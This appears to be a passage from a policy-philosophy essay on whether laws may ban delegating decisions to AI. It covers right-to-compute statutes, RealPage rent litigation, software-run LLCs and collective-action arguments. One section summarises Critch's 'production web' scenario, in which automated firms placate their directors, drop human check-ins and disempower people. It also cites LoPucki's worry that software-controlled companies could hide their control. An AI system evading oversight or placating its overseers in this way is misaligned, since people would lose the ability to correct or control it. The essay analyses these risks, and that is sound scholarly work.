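None of this refutes the moral argument. Holmes was writing about what judges may strike down, and he said explicitly that his own opinion of the economics did not matter. A legislator deciding whether to pass a ban still has to explain why two willing parties may not do business as they like, and the fact that courts would uphold the ban does not justify it. She could draw on Mill himself, who had considered a case for limiting working hours by law, or on the American lawyer Robert Hale, who later argued that markets are full of coercion that the law itself creates.

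### Right-to-compute laws

Some American legislators want to give computing, by statute, roughly the protection that judges stopped giving contracts in 1937. Montana was the first state to pass such a law, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025), and the governor signed it on 16 April 2025. The bill came from the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank, and its sponsor, Daniel Zolnikov, serves on the institute's board. Zolnikov told Pluribus News (*Montana emerges as tech policy leader*) that there had been "a lot of very bad AI legislation" and that he wanted his state to go the opposite way.

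Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), state and local government may restrict the private ownership or lawful use of "computational resources" only where the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The resources include hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning. A compelling interest is one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that no less restrictive means can achieve. The act gives four examples and allows for others:

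- making critical infrastructure that AI controls have a risk management policy;
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public;
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly spread harmful deepfakes;
- stopping nuisances, such as noise, from data centres.

The Montana bill, which was meant to protect human freedom, at one point included in its title a requirement for "shutdown capabilities" at AI-controlled infrastructure. The state dropped this form of human control from the final act, which requires operators only to have a policy.

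The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts model bills for state legislators, promotes a similar act. ALEC says the act "flips the burden of proof from the citizen to the government". This puts the presumption of liberty into statute and sets a far stricter test than the one in Lochner v. New York, where Justice Peckham asked only whether the law was reasonable.

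Progress elsewhere has been slow. New Hampshire's version did not become law, and its official status in June 2026 was "interim study", according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). An Ohio committee approved an amended bill on 10 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025), but in August the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392* page still showed no vote by the full House. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports that an Idaho measure never got past committee and that South Dakota's legislators were considering one. It also reports critics' fear that the laws will mainly benefit large companies that want to build data centres without local interference.

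The Montana test would probably apply to a ban on delegation, because the ban would restrict the intended use of software designed to act without approval. Whether the ban would pass depends on whom it protects.

| Ban | Interest the state might claim | How it would fare |
|---|---|---|
| The retired woman must approve each trade | Her own savings and skills | Badly, since she is not "the public" and a warning would restrict her less |
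| A human must decide whom the furniture firm hires | Fair treatment of applicants | Doubtfully, since a right to human review would restrict the firm less |
| A human must approve the firm's prices | Letting rivals keep deciding without losing business | Doubtfully, since a court may not think this interest is "of the highest order" |
| No AI may cast a ballot | Elections that citizens themselves decide | Well, since American courts already treat fair elections as a compelling interest |

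Supporters of the price rule could fairly say that nothing milder would remove the competitive penalty, so they would pass the part of the test that defeats most restrictions. But they would also have to persuade a judge that a workshop owner's wish to set her own prices belongs in the same category as fraud and failing power stations, and I doubt many judges would agree.

The act has two further weaknesses as a protection for delegation. It covers only use "for lawful purposes", so defenders of a ban could argue that the ban itself makes the use unlawful. Judges would probably reject that argument, since it would let any restriction escape the act's test. The act is also an ordinary statute, so a later legislature can repeal it or pass a ban that overrides it. In practice it mainly restrains cities, counties and agencies. Its preamble traces the right to the property and free-expression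 clauses of Montana's constitution, which also bind the legislature, but Montana's courts would have to agree that those clauses include it.

### RealPage and the right to take advice

Free speech has so far been a more useful argument than freedom of contract. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. After federal and state authorities accused it of helping landlords fix prices, more than a dozen cities and counties passed laws against such software. Most of the laws listed in Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026) target software that helps landlords coordinate rents, often by using competitors' private data.

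RealPage sued Berkeley, California, in April 2025, arguing that the city's ban on coordinated pricing algorithms violated the First Amendment. The city delayed the ban to save legal costs and leave room for a settlement, and the city attorney proposed amendments that November (Brown, 2025, *Amendments to Ordinance Prohibiting the Sale or Use of Coordinated Pricing Algorithms*).

The ban took effect in January 2026, and RealPage dropped its suit on 14 January under terms that bar it from bringing the same claims again.

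In October 2025, New York became the first state to ban landlords from setting rents on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function", which covers collecting and analysing rental data from several owners. RealPage's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) argues that recommendations are speech and that the law punishes landlords who have made no agreement with one another. The company says that its current software generates recommendations without competitors' private data and that landlords are free to reject them. The memorandum also cites a sponsor's concession that the law "may" stop "mom-and-pop style landlords" from asking ChatGPT to analyse rents it finds online.

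Letitia James, New York's attorney general, answered in January 2026 that pricing algorithms can let landlords charge far more than a competitive market would allow, Multifamily Dive reports. She also accused RealPage of trying to weaken antitrust law, according to May (2026) in *RealPage rent-setting ban challenge could erode antitrust laws, New York AG says*.

On 29 September 2026 Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked the provision on landlords but left the rest of the law in force. According to Devlin (2026), in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, she held that the recommendations are commercial speech even though software generates them. A state may restrict commercial speech only if the restriction reasonably fits its goals, and she thought New York would probably fail to show this. But she called the decision a "close call" and found RealPage only "marginally"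 likely to win, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*. New York has asked her to reconsider, and RealPage has urged her to stand by the ruling.

The First Amendment gives the liberty objection limited support, because it best protects software that only advises, which a ban on delegation would leave legal anyway. RealPage's argument depends on a landlord who hears a recommendation and then decides. If the AI sets the rent itself, there may be no recommendation for anyone to hear. In *Expressions Hair Design v. Schneiderman* (2017), the Supreme Court distinguished rules about how shops describe their prices, which regulate speech, from rules about how much they may charge, which regulate conduct.

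A contract between a landlord and a software company that works by coordinating rents wrongs the tenants, who never signed it, even if both parties are happy with it. Freedom of contract has never been a strong defence for a cartel. A law that also covers a landlord with two flats and a chatbot needs a separate justification, because she may not be coordinating with anyone.

### Whether a firm has the same claim as its owners

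RealPage, most of its customers and the furniture firm are all companies. Even at the height of the Lochner era, the Supreme Court held in *Northwestern National Life Insurance Co. v. Riggs* (1906) that the Fourteenth Amendment protects the liberty "of natural, not artificial persons". The court did not apply this distinction consistently, but the distinction raises a fair question about premise 1, since a company has no life of its own to run.

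One view is that a company exists on terms the law grants. In the *Dartmouth College* case of 1819, Chief Justice John Marshall described a corporation as "an artificial being" that has only the properties its charter gives it. The most valuable of these today is limited liability. Suppose the furniture firm has assets worth £200,000 and its AI runs up debts of £500,000. The owners lose the firm but normally keep their houses, and the creditors lose £300,000. A timber merchant could have asked the owners for a personal guarantee, but a customer whose chair collapsed could not. If the law lets owners pass such losses to other people, it can reasonably attach conditions.

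The opposing view starts from the liberty of a firm's owners. Mill held that the liberty of individuals implies a liberty to combine "for any purpose not involving harm to others", within the same limits. If each owner may let an AI choose her groceries, the owners do not obviously lose the right to let one choose the firm's timber when they act together. The Supreme Court reasoned along these lines in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), where it let family-owned companies refuse on religious grounds to pay for certain contraceptives. The majority thought that protecting such companies' rights protects their owners. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg answered in dissent that owners who incorporate separate themselves from the company to escape its debts, and asked why the separation should hold only when it suits them.

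Her point is a good one, but the state's grant of limited liability explains only why it may set conditions, not whether any particular condition is sensible. This suggests that conditions should relate to what limited liability makes possible. Compulsory insurance against an AI's mistakes clearly does, because limited liability can leave the victims of those mistakes unpaid. A requirement that humans approve every price is harder to connect to limited liability.

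The association argument also weakens as a company grows. All the furniture firm's owners agreed to the arrangement, but a large listed company may have hundreds of thousands of shareholders, many of whom save through pension funds and do not know they own the shares. When its managers hand decisions to AI, they are hardly carrying out a plan the owners share for their lives.

### Human directors and companies without people

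Company law already requires some human involvement that owners cannot waive. Section 141(b) of Delaware's General Corporation Law requires every director to be a natural person. The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be a natural person, so the others may be companies. In both places, shareholders could not appoint an AI as their only director, even if they all agreed.

Rules requiring company directors to be human are much less restrictive than a ban on delegation would be. Delaware lets a corporation's business be managed "under the direction of" its board, so human directors can authorise an AI to set prices all year, provided they still oversee the company. The rules guarantee that a court has someone to question, disqualify or hold liable. They also burden firms very little, since one person can fill the role and every competitor has to do the same, which may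 be why hardly anyone regards them as an attack on liberty.

Other kinds of company have looser rules. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that American law might already let software run a company with no human members. The method uses a limited liability company, or LLC, whose operating agreement can replace many of the usual rules:

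1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a certain AI decides.
3. She gives the company its money and property.
4. She resigns, leaving the agreement in force.

Under a widely copied model statute, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override that rule. An AI would not itself be a legal person, but it could own property and make contracts through the LLC, which is one.

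Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, accepted in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that software could legally control a company, but argued that this is dangerous. He expected such companies to do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human to imprison is an advantage. They could hide that software controls them, and move to another jurisdiction if one tried to regulate them. Because states compete for company registrations, he doubted that any government could stop them on its own. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes on AI, disputed the legal premise, arguing that courts would not read the statutes as Bayern does.

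The liberty objection does not support a company like this. It applies to people who delegate to their own AI, and once the founder resigns, no one owns the AI. The company also has no owners who could claim freedom of association. The founder could claim a right to dispose of her property as she likes, but the law has long limited how far people can control wealth after they part with it.

Some legislators want to close the gap. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient, deny them legal personhood, and bar them from serving as officers, directors or managers of companies. A Missouri bill has similar aims. Ohio's legislature has also been considering a right to compute, which is compatible with House Bill 469 because a right to use a tool does not include a right to make it a company director. The furniture firm could carry on as before if courts read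 "manager" to mean only the legal office, but the bill would ban delegation if they read it to cover any software that does a manager's work.

### The furniture firm and the sole trader

The furniture firm therefore has a claim, though a weaker one than the retired woman's. The state may require that a human director answer for what the AI does and that the firm be able to pay for any damage. It may also give job applicants a right to a human decision. It would need a further reason to stop the AI from buying timber. The owners would still lose some liberty, but it is liberty in how they make money through a legal device, and a legislature can justify that loss with a good public reason that falls short of Montana's test.

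An upholsterer who works alone in her garage is a harder case. Her AI quotes prices, takes bookings and orders fabric. She has no limited liability, so if the AI orders £20,000 worth of velvet by mistake, the merchant can pursue her personal savings. The argument from the state's grant of limited liability therefore does not apply to her. She is an adult running her own affairs, and her business takes up most of her waking life.

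Suppose a garage owner who delegates work to an AI forms a company and becomes its sole director, keeping the same garage, customers and AI. It would be odd if incorporating ended her freedom to delegate, because it changes very little except who bears the loss if the business cannot pay. That change could justify requiring insurance.

A business's size may be a better guide than its legal form. Portland, Oregon, lets tenants sue for damages over algorithmic rents if the owner has 16 or more units, according to Morgan Lewis. But a threshold like this tracks how much harm a business can do, and a small business can still treat a customer badly.

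A legislator also cannot easily separate the upholsterer's seemingly private decisions, such as how many hours she works, from her commercial ones, such as the price she quotes, because her prices affect her hours. If her AI raises its quotes by a fifth and a third of her customers go elsewhere, she has Fridays off, so the AI has changed her hours as well as her prices.

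## The collective-action reply

A Victorian factory hand who wanted a shorter day could not simply choose to work less for lower pay, as a self-employed upholsterer can. Mill used his case to explain how a law can restrict people and still carry out their wishes. Supporters of a ban on delegation to AI apply the same reasoning to a workshop owner who wants to keep setting her own prices. She and her rivals may all want to do this, but none of them can afford to unless the others do too. A ban would then let them act on their own judgment about how to run a business.

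If that is right, premise 5 is too strict, because the state could sometimes forbid conduct that wrongs nobody when the people it restrains want everyone restrained together.

### Mill's nine-hour day

In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), Mill argued that governments should mostly leave business alone because people judge their own interests best. One of his exceptions, in Book V, chapter XI, covers laws meant "to give effect to that judgment" when people can act on it only together.

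Mill asked readers to suppose that factory workers would be better off working nine hours a day instead of ten, for the same or nearly the same pay, and that most of them knew it. A man who stopped after nine hours on his own would lose his job or a tenth of his wages. A general promise to stop would not last either. Once nearly everyone earned ten hours' pay for nine hours' work, anyone who worked a tenth hour would earn an extra hour's wages on top, so the temptation to break the promise would be greatest when almost everyone kept it. As more men gave in, the rest would have to follow, until everyone worked ten hours for the old pay. Mill concluded that the workers might be unable to get what they wanted unless they turned their agreement into "an engagement under penalty".

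Mill would have preferred a custom of short hours that left anyone free to work longer, and he turned to law only because he expected the custom to collapse. He also said that he would not recommend such a law in the circumstances of his day, and that whether shorter hours would leave wages intact was a question of fact. Supporters of a ban can therefore use the form of his argument, but they have to supply their own facts.

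Mill used a similar argument in *On Liberty* to defend a weekly day of rest. He thought the law was justified in stopping most industry on that day because people who work on it can force others to work too. He added that this gave no reason to restrict what people do with their leisure. Likewise, the collective-action reply applies to the furniture firm but not to the retired woman, who competes with nobody over her dinners.

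### Hockey helmets

The best-known modern example of the problem comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling. His paper *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) quotes a *Newsweek* report on why ice hockey players still played without helmets after the Boston player Teddy Green suffered a brain injury from a stick. Some were vain, some feared ridicule, and many believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One player said it was foolish not to wear one, but that he didn't "because the other guys don't". He added that "nobody would mind" if the league made helmets compulsory. Another, Don Awrey, said he would start wearing one whatever anyone thought, but Schelling notes that he did not, as television viewers in Boston could see.

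Schelling treats such cases as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Each person has the same two options, and one is better for him whatever the others do. But the more people choose the other option, the better off everyone is, and if a large enough group chooses it, its members do better than if nobody had. He calls the size of the smallest such group $k$. Since each member would do better still by leaving the group, it holds together only through an enforceable contract, coercion or conscience.

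A rule can also change what a choice means to other people. As Schelling points out, a player who chooses to wear a helmet may look cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball player is timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. Likewise, an owner who insists on approving every price may look old-fashioned to her bank until the law requires all owners to do so.

One player's guess that nobody would mind a helmet rule is weak evidence of what other players think. According to a 2005 column in the Taipei Times, hockey players almost always favour such a rule when they vote in secret ballots. Those votes are much closer to the evidence a legislator would want. But a helmet rule barely affects spectators, whereas a ban on AI pricing might leave anyone who buys a table worse off.

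### A furniture trade in numbers

To test the argument with invented numbers, suppose a trade consists of many small furniture makers, and let $d$ be the share of them that delegate their pricing and buying to AI. An owner who keeps humans in these decisions makes a profit of $6-6d$, and one who delegates makes $12-5d$. Both profits fall as $d$ rises, because firms that delegate win customers by cutting prices. For some owners, staying involved is worth another 4.

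| | Nobody delegates | Everyone delegates | Everyone else delegates but she or he doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner who values involvement | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Indifferent owner | 6 | 7 | 0 |

An owner who values involvement always gains by delegating, since

$$(12-5d)-(6-6d+4)=2+d,$$

which is positive whatever her rivals do. The indifferent owner gains even more. So everyone delegates and everyone ends up with 7, although she would have had 10 if nobody had delegated. Her decision to delegate shows what she prefers given her rivals' behaviour. It doesn't show that she prefers a trade in which everyone delegates, and a ban would be worth 3 to her.

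The same ban would cost the indifferent owner 1. If a share $v$ of owners value involvement, the total effect on owners, per firm, is

$$3v-(1-v)=4v-1,$$

so owners gain in total when more than a quarter of them value involvement. But delegation also benefits customers. If a ban raises prices enough to cost them 2 for each firm in the trade, the total becomes $4v-3$, and the share has to exceed three quarters.

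In this example, if every firm in the trade delegates, this creates 3 units of wealth per firm, 1 for the owner and 2 for the customers. A ban gives up that wealth to secure something worth 4 units to each owner who cares about it and nothing to anyone else.

### Students who would pay for everyone to quit

The economists Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern among social media users in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, using experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. They call a product a trap if people use it only because others do, and would prefer that it did not exist.

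The researchers first asked each student how much she would need to be paid to shut down her TikTok or Instagram account for four weeks while her fellow students kept theirs. They would later draw an amount at random and offer it to her only if her answers implied that she would accept it, so she had nothing to gain by exaggerating. Next they asked how much she would need if every other participant at her university were also being asked to quit. Finally they asked how much she would pay, or need to receive, for all participants, including her, to quit together. The amounts below come from *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on the study.

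| Average answer for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To quit alone, users wanted | $55 | $47 |
| To quit when others were also being asked to, users wanted | $39 | $37 |
| For everyone to quit, users would pay | $24 | $6 |
| For everyone to quit, users and non-users together would pay | $43 | $9 |

The average TikTok user required $55 to leave by herself but would have paid $24 to leave with everyone else. Of the students, 57% wished to live in a world without TikTok and 58% in one without Instagram. Only 5% wished the same of map apps, which the researchers included for comparison, so the students did not simply dislike technology. Among users who wished their platform did not exist, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out.

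The last stage had real consequences only if the researchers could recruit two thirds of the students at a university. In the working-paper version, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) reported that participants put the chance of this at about 45% for Instagram. Students who thought it more likely valued the platforms even less, so doubt about the offer probably did not cause the result.

The experiment supports the collective-action reply on one important point, because it shows that people can pay to use something, or demand money to give it up, and still sincerely want a rule against it. But social media is an imperfect guide to AI delegation. A student who leaves Instagram loses touch with her friends but has no customers, whereas a furniture maker who refuses to delegate loses sales to competitors who offer her customers cheaper furniture. The students also knew the platforms well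 and were considering a break of only four weeks, while a furniture maker voting on a permanent ban would have to guess what life would be like with and without it. Finally, the students wanted to be rid of a product rather than to keep making decisions themselves.

Users also disagree more than the averages suggest. The average value users placed on Instagram was negative, but only 46% of them valued it negatively. Bursztyn and colleagues doubt that a ban for adults makes sense, partly because many users benefit. They prefer warning labels, rules on design features or perhaps moderate taxes.

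### A loss that nobody chose

The furniture example concerns one trade, but similar decisions across many trades could produce a much larger loss. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a "production web" that grows out of ordinary business decisions:

1. Software companies sell assistants that recommend more profitable decisions, and managers find that the software can do most of their jobs.
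2. Companies that don't automate their decisions fall behind, so nearly all of them do.
3. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another, faster than banks or regulators can follow.
4. Customers get cheap goods, so nobody can show a court that the companies have harmed anyone.
5. Directors can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or only placate them.
6. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too heavily to stop them, and the companies use up resources that humans need to survive.

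Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that keep up by automating themselves, and the ending is the same. Competitive pressure drives each version, so replacing or correcting any one company would not help. Countries with strict rules either relax them or lose influence to countries without them.

Critch says that the companies' real objectives were opaque products of training, so the story does not cleanly fit the case of loyal AI. In the comments, Paul Christiano asked why a company whose AI served its shareholders would stop benefiting them. Critch answered that each board might tell its AI to stop checking in, because the meetings slowed the company down. The AI would warn the directors that it would then follow their wishes less closely, and they would tell it to go ahead. Every board would want the others to stop doing this, but any board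 that stopped first would fall behind. The boards would face the workshop owner's problem on a larger scale, even if every AI obeyed its instructions.

The boards might still escape the collective-action problem. Loyal AI systems could help their owners negotiate a binding agreement. One admiring reader of Critch's post also doubted that markets are efficient enough for its scenario to happen, since large companies can stay inefficient for years and customers can rebel. How much political leverage people would lose as the economy stopped depending on them is a question about democratic self-government.

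Mill's workers already wanted shorter hours, so a legislator could claim to be giving effect to their judgment by limiting hours. For most of Critch's story, people are pleased with each step, and they regret it only when it is too late. A legislator who banned automation early would therefore be overriding what people currently want. She would have to argue that automation endangers other people, which the harm principle allows, and she would need evidence about that danger instead of evidence about owners' wishes.

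A ban also works only if it covers enough of the market. Suppose that a fifth of the firms in the furniture example are abroad and delegate regardless of the local law. Under the ban, a local owner who values involvement then gets 8.8, instead of the 10 they would get if the ban covered every firm, and an indifferent owner gets 4.8 instead of 6. Local owners gain in total only if more than 55% of them value involvement, up from a quarter when the ban covers every firm. If more than half the firms are abroad, the ban makes even the owners who value involvement worse off.

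In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks what rules requiring human oversight would do about people who merely front for an AI. Such rules are harder to enforce than a rule that players wear helmets, because an inspector cannot easily see whether an owner has thought about a price. If indifferent owners comply by approving everything without reading it, their firms keep most of their speed, and the workshop owner faces nearly the same competition as before.

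### Owners who disagree

Schelling's player thought nobody would mind a helmet rule, but in most trades somebody would mind a ban on delegation. If 60% of the furniture makers value involvement, a ban makes the other 40% lose 1 each. The ban binds some people who want it and others who don't, so its supporters cannot defend it as though everyone it binds had agreed.

Compensation would answer part of this complaint. In the 60% case, the owners who gain could pay each dissenter 1 and still be well ahead, though they could not also cover their customers' losses. Above 75%, they could compensate everyone. A dissenter who cared only about money would have little left to complain about if they actually paid him, but he would still be poorer if they could pay and did not.

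Some dissenters would lose much more than 1. If the upholsterer had chronic fatigue, a ban might end her business. Exempting her would harm the others very little, since an owner who does not delegate loses only 0.06 for each additional 1% of firms that do. The harm becomes serious only when many firms qualify for exemptions.

Mill's workers included dissenters too, men who wanted to work longer and earn more. He would have liked to leave them free, and he accepted compulsion only on the assumption that their freedom would deprive everyone else of the shorter day. The same reasoning is the best answer a supporter of the ban can give. One group of owners will be disappointed either way, because a ban stops those who want to delegate, and without it those who want to stay involved cannot afford to.

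Unless market pressure on an individual is itself a form of coercion, the presumption of liberty gives more weight to people disappointed by a ban than to people disappointed by its absence, because only the ban threatens anyone with a penalty. A narrow gain in total welfare is therefore too little to justify binding people who want to delegate. Their losses should be small or compensated, and the gain to others should be large.

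### Why ordinary competition is different

Every baker in a town might like a two-hour lunch break, and each might stay open only because the others do. If this were enough to justify a law, any trade could ban whatever made its members work harder, at its customers' expense. Mill held that disappointed competitors have no right to protection from fair competition, and the workshop owner looks very much like such a competitor.

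An owner's lost sales are no argument for a ban. If none of the furniture makers valued involvement, delegation would still take customers from anyone who refused it, but a ban would leave owners worse off by 1 and customers by 2 per firm, and benefit nobody. The case for a ban therefore depends entirely on the 4 that an owner's involvement is worth to her. Lower prices compensate society for the sales a slow firm loses, but they do not compensate an owner for losing a part of her work that she cared about, and buyers of tables have no reason to pay her for it. The bakers could make the same argument if they cared enough about lunch. Supporters of the reply should accept this, and also that the argument would fail for most trades once customers' losses are counted.

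The collective-action reply does not depend on what owners enjoy. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that replace workers with AI when those workers are also customers. A firm that automates a task keeps the whole saving, $s$. The dismissed worker then spends less, which reduces the industry's sales by $\ell$, but with $N$ equal firms, the firm that dismissed the worker loses only $\ell/N$. Each firm therefore automates more than is best for the firms as a group, even if they all foresee the result.

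In one of their illustrations, AI costs 30% of a worker's wage, dismissed workers recover 30% of their income, and workers spend half their income in the industry. On a wage of 100, automating a task saves the firm 70 and costs the industry 35 in sales. With very many firms, they automate twice as much as would maximise their combined profit, though owners still do better with some automation than with none. Putting the same numbers into the model's profit formula shows that a complete ban would leave owners with exactly the profit they make under unrestricted automation, as long as the difficulty of automating the last tasks stops firms short of dismissing everyone. Workers would earn more under the ban.

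Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on automation over a prohibition. The mechanism they describe depends on lost wages, so it applies if the furniture firm dismisses its timber buyer, but not if a workshop owner hands her own pricing to an AI and keeps her income.

In two other models, sensible individual choices can leave a group worse off. In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026), people use AI because it helps them, and later systems trained on its output become less varied and less accurate. In *Collaborating with GenAI* (2025), even a tiny private benefit from AI can lead members of a team to stop making an effort, which greatly reduces what they produce together. These are reasons to worry about how people create text and share work, but they have little bearing on whether a human should approve the price of a table.

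### Whether a pact would be enough

Owners who want to keep humans involved could agree among themselves to do so, and the liberty objection would respect their agreement. But an unenforced promise would fail for the reason Mill gave. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas likewise argue that promises won't restrain firms when each one profits from automating regardless of what the others do.

A binding contract has better prospects. Suppose every furniture maker values involvement, and a share $p$ of them keep humans in their decisions. Each of these owners then gets $4+6p$, which is more than 7 once $p$ exceeds one half, so Schelling's $k$ is just over half the trade. A pact covering 60% gives its members 7.6 each, but the owners outside it get 10, so everyone would rather be outside. A contract that takes effect only once 60% have signed could deal with this, but it could not bind a firm that opens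 the following year. Schelling notes that whalers who limit their catch gain nothing if enough others hunt without limit.

Competition law is another obstacle. An agreement among rivals to stop using a technology that lowers prices looks a lot like a cartel, and a court might refuse to enforce it or even punish the rivals for making it. A legislature could permit such pacts, under supervision, without forcing anybody to join.

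Sometimes owners would need only reassurance that most of their rivals wouldn't delegate. If involvement were worth 6.5 to each owner instead of 4, she would do best to keep humans in charge as long as fewer than half her rivals delegated. A trade that started that way could stay that way without penalties, because no owner would gain by delegating first. Schelling distinguishes arrangements like this, which hold once people expect them to, from those that need enforcement.

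Customers could help too, if enough of them paid extra for furniture from firms run by people. The premium would have to be worth between 2 and 3 per firm to cover what an owner loses by not delegating, and customers would have to believe the label saying that people run the firm. In an experiment reported in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), people gave up money to punish peers who had used language models. They punished peers who reported low use more harshly than peers whose low use they could see. Some people evidently care how others work, but they may not trust an honest declaration.

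Members of Bursztyn's team have founded a company, Nomo, that encourages groups to take breaks from social media together, and they say it is an open question whether such schemes will spread. Mill seems right here that custom and contract should come first, with a penalty only if they fail. A supporter of a ban should be able to explain why a pact would fail in the trade it would cover.

### When the trade asks for the ban

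If 60% of the furniture makers value involvement, a majority would vote for a ban. Owners would gain 1.4 per firm and customers would lose 2. The law would do more harm than good, even if the owners sincerely described it as a defence of human judgment. In a footnote, Schelling notes that organising a group's restraint is the group's problem, "not necessarily ours", and that its members may be "conspirators organizing a monopoly".

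Mill's other main example of the argument shows how hard it can be to tell the difference. He praised Edward Gibbon Wakefield's plan to put a high price on unoccupied land in the colonies, so that labourers would work for wages for some years before buying farms. Mill thought the labourers would gain in the end, since they too could hire help once they owned land. But existing landowners would get hired help at once.

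A ban on AI pricing could similarly protect established furniture makers from newcomers who planned to compete through automation, and those newcomers can't vote on the ban if their firms don't exist yet. A legislator therefore cannot rely only on a ballot of owners. She also has to weigh what customers and possible entrants would lose, and find out whether the owners want to stay involved or only want higher prices.

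### What owners would have to prefer

The reply works only if owners value involvement within a certain range, which in the furniture example is between 1 and 7. An owner in that range wants everyone restrained but would delegate if her rivals did. An owner who values involvement at less than 1 does better when everyone delegates, so she would oppose the ban. An owner who values it at more than 7 would refuse to delegate whatever her rivals did, so she doesn't need a ban to stay involved, though she would earn more with one.

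Watching what owners do cannot identify an owner who values involvement, because she and the indifferent owner both delegate. A poll asking whether humans should stay in charge is not much better, since it mentions no price. The method Bursztyn and colleagues used with students would be more informative. In a trade where everyone already delegates, researchers could ask each owner how much she would have to be paid to stop alone, and how much she would pay, or have to be paid, for the whole trade to stop. In the example, an owner who values involvement would have to be paid 3 to stop alone and would pay up to 3 for everyone to stop. An indifferent owner would have to be paid 7 to stop alone and 1 for everyone to stop.

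If the ban would raise profits, though, an indifferent owner might offer to pay for it too. The researchers should therefore ask the second question again, this time telling owners to assume that they would not keep the extra profit. Owners who are then no longer willing to pay wanted the ban because it would raise prices.

They should also ask about each kind of decision separately, since the students felt differently about TikTok and maps. An owner may love choosing timber but be glad never to see another invoice. A ban covering both would protect her role in choosing timber but also stop her from delegating the invoices.

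Bartling and colleagues measured a 16.7% premium on control in the laboratory, which gives a rough idea of how demanding the condition is. For a furniture maker with a profit of 6, the premium is about 1, the point at which a ban would leave her neither better nor worse off. Someone who has spent twenty years building a workshop may well value control four times as much as a laboratory subject does, but supporters of a ban would have to show that she does, and that most of her competitors do too.

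## The reply from coercion

Supporters of the collective-action reply can accept that the workshop owner delegates voluntarily, but other critics of the liberty objection deny this. Premise 4 covers only informed, voluntary delegation, so it does not apply if competition forces people to delegate. In that case, a legislator could describe a ban as protecting their liberty.

Four people in the furniture trade might let an AI decide something, each for a different reason:

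- One of the furniture firm's owners delegates because she wants to.
- The workshop owner across town, after years of approving every price, delegates because her rivals do.
- The firm's timber buyer, an employee, lets the AI choose the timber because her employers have told her to.
- A customer with a broken chair explains the problem to an AI because the firm no longer has a person who answers the phone.

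Only the two owners are delegating. The buyer is carrying out her employers' decision to delegate, and the customer has to accept it. The liberty objection protects a person's use of her own AI, so it is not a reason to leave the buyer or the customer without help. A law that helped them would restrict the firm, whose owners could object on grounds of freedom of contract.

### Nozick on acting within one's rights

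Robert Nozick's definition of voluntary choice suits the liberty objection best. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he held that when other people's actions limit someone's options, her choice is involuntary only if they had no right to act as they did. He imagined 26 women and 26 men who all want to marry and who agree on how attractive everyone is. The most attractive pair marry, then the next, until the last two can marry only each other. Each of them would have preferred someone else, but Nozick thought they still marry voluntarily, because everyone who married before them had a right to do so.

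On this view, the workshop owner delegates voluntarily even if the alternative is bankruptcy, because her rivals have a right to use software and their customers have a right to buy the cheaper table. Her choice would be involuntary if her rivals had threatened to burn down her timber shed.

E-International Relations' *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?* sets out the conditions Nozick had earlier listed for coercion by threat. Among other things, one person must threaten to do something if another acts in a certain way, the threat must be intended to stop her, and she must refrain at least partly because of it. Nobody has done this to the workshop owner, since customers who walk past her window aren't trying to change how she sets prices. But employers who tell the timber buyer that they will dismiss her for choosing the timber herself seem to meet these conditions. Nozick's two tests can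 therefore give different results, since she may face a threat and still, by the later definition, comply voluntarily if her employers have a right to dismiss her.

The political philosopher Serena Olsaretti criticises this definition in *Freedom, Force and Choice* (1998), arguing that defences of an unregulated market depend on building moral judgments into the idea of voluntariness. For example, a supporter of the ban thinks that furniture firms should have no right to delegate their pricing. Someone who replies that the workshop owner acts voluntarily, because her rivals are within their rights, has assumed that firms do have that right.

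### Hale on property and pressure

The American lawyer Robert Hale noticed this circularity half a century before Nozick wrote. In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), he complained that people call pressure coercive because they think it unjustified, and then condemn it because it is coercive. He preferred to use the word without moral judgment.

Hale was reviewing a textbook by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who wanted the state to prevent private compulsion and otherwise mostly leave business alone. Hale argued that the state takes part in private compulsion whenever it enforces property rights. In his simplest example, the law forbids a hungry man to eat a bag of peanuts without the owner's consent, which the owner will give for five cents. The man pays to escape a prohibition that the owner can keep in force or lift.

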